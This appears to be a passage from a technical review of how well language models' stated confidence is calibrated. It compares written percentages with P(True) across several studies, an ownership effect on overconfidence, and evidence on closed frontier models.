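With TruthfulQA included, written confidence had a lower ECE than confidence estimated from samples in 12 of 15 comparisons when the model gave one guess, and in 14 when it gave four. Tian and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer didn't help.

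Better calibration didn't always come with better discrimination. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, stated confidence had less than half the ECE of confidence estimated from samples, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues describe their ECE as using squared gaps, so its values aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found almost the opposite in 2026. Written percentages were worse calibrated than P(True) for all six chat models and all six base models. For example, Llama 3.1 8B with its chat template had an ECE of 0.51 for written percentages and 0.23 for P(True).

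Differences in which answers were scored may explain much of this conflict. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's preferred answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four MMLU options into the prompt in turn and asked for the model's confidence in it, so three-quarters of the answers were wrong.

Suppose a model picks the right option on 80% of questions and writes "80%" beside any answer it is asked about. Its P(True) is 0.95 for the option it prefers and 0.05 for each of the others. The two tests then give opposite rankings:

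| Confidence | ECE, preferred answer only | ECE, all four options |
|---|---|---|
| Written percentage | 0 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On preferred answers, the constant 80% happens to match the accuracy. Across all four options, only 25% of the answers are right, so 80% is far too high. P(True) does better there because it falls when the model is given an option it would not choose. Testing the preferred answer suits a user who asks a question and reads the reply, while testing all the options suits someone who wants the model to check answers from elsewhere.

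Other differences between the studies could matter too:

- **The prompt.** Asking for the answer first and the probability in a second turn, which is closer to the 2026 design, raised GPT-3.5's ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.340. That is worse than the 0.256 from samples.
- **How the researchers read the number.** Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't let the models write freely. They scored every percentage from 0 to 100 by its log probability, subtracted its log probability in a prompt without the question, and took the highest result. This may not be the figure that the model would have written.
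- **The models.** The earlier study used large chat models from 2023, mostly closed, and the later one used newer open models, two of them with only 4 billion parameters.

The choice of answers can't be the whole explanation. Tian and colleagues also tested a version of P(True) on GPT-3.5's own answers, estimating the probability from samples. It did worse than written confidence with one guess on all three datasets. Running both designs on the same models would show how much each difference between them contributes.

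Later results are mixed. Xia and colleagues found that written confidence won the fewest comparisons across 12 chat models, but they could test it with only one of their four prompt styles, so it had fewer chances to win. On MATH, as shown above, written confidence was much better calibrated than token probability.

### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model trusts an answer more when it appears to be its own. In one version, they put the answer in the assistant's turn of the chat template, and the user then asked how confident the model was in "your answer". In the other, the user gave both the question and the answer in one message and asked about "the answer".

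These are the ECEs on MMLU for the chat models. "Own" means the answer was in the assistant's turn, and "user" means it was in the user's turn.

| Model | P(True), own | P(True), user | Percentage, own | Percentage, user | Phrase, own | Phrase, user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.233 | 0.161 | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.441 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.113 | 0.022 | 0.414 | 0.394 | 0.451 | 0.426 |
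| Qwen3 4B | 0.214 | 0.212 | 0.654 | 0.461 | 0.545 | 0.134 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.676 | 0.329 | 0.567 | 0.131 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.655 | 0.403 | 0.713 | 0.592 | 0.548 | 0.280 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.318 | 0.192 | 0.677 | 0.362 | 0.456 | 0.265 |
| Average | 0.288 | 0.190 | 0.608 | 0.429 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

When the answer appeared as the model's own, ECE was higher on average by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. Average confidence was also higher, by 0.158, 0.181 and 0.268 respectively. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, would have had the opposite effect.

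This suggests a simple fix that needs no training but takes one more call per answer. After the model answers, the tester starts a new conversation, puts the question and the answer in the user's message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. This only partly reduces the error. With the answer in the user's message, the chat models' average ECE for P(True) was still about twice the base models' 0.096.

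Overconfidence is also visible here without an answer key. Only one of four options can be right, so a model's confidences in them should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from about 198% to 315% for the model's own answers, depending on the method, and from about 135% to 243% for the user's answers.

The experiment changes the wording along with the position of the answer, so "your" might account for part of the effect. Because the models are so overconfident and three-quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. Comparing AUROC would show whether the models separate right answers from wrong ones better when the answer is in the user's turn, or just give lower confidence.

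Some of the phrase results also look too good. With the answer in the user's turn, Qwen3 4B's Brier score was 0.060, but the model chose the right letter on only 73% of questions. At that accuracy, even perfectly calibrated option probabilities would give an expected Brier score of at least 0.0675. To score 0.060, the model would have to be much better at judging options one by one than at choosing among them, so the test needs repeating.

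The effect did appear on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and an open-ended version of MMLU, where the model judged a single answer to each question. The average increase in ECE ranged from 0.063 to 0.181.

### Closed frontier models

Most users of a commercial model can see only its text, so stated confidence is often the easiest indication of its confidence for them to get. People do seem to act on confidence figures. In a study of 181 participants by Kapoor and colleagues, people tended to follow an assistant's answers when its confidence was high and informative, and mostly ignored confidences that the researchers had generated at random.

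Little evidence has been published on recent closed models. The nine recent model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense surveyed gave no calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested an earlier model, GPT-5.2, for the ownership effect on MMLU. When the answer appeared as the model's own, ECE was higher by 0.077 for P(True), 0.087 for percentages and 0.113 for phrases. These differences suggest that the fix can help a closed model, but they don't give GPT-5.2's actual calibration error.

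Calibration results on benchmarks designed to be hard for the best models, such as Humanity's Last Exam, need careful reading because a newer model can have a lower calibration error just by answering more questions correctly, with no change in how it states confidence. A model that always writes "90%" has an ECE of 0.80 if it gets 10% of the questions right and 0.40 if it gets 50% right.

Outsiders can also train a separate model to estimate a closed model's confidence. This predictor doesn't need the answering model's hidden states, as Mistral 7B's success in judging Llama 2 7B's answers shows. Xia and colleagues trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on about 1,000 to 2,000 graded examples per dataset, using only the questions and answers as input. Its ECE stayed fairly stable as accuracy varied between tasks and models, unlike that of written confidence. However, a low ECE for the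 predictor doesn't mean that users can trust the percentages the closed model writes.
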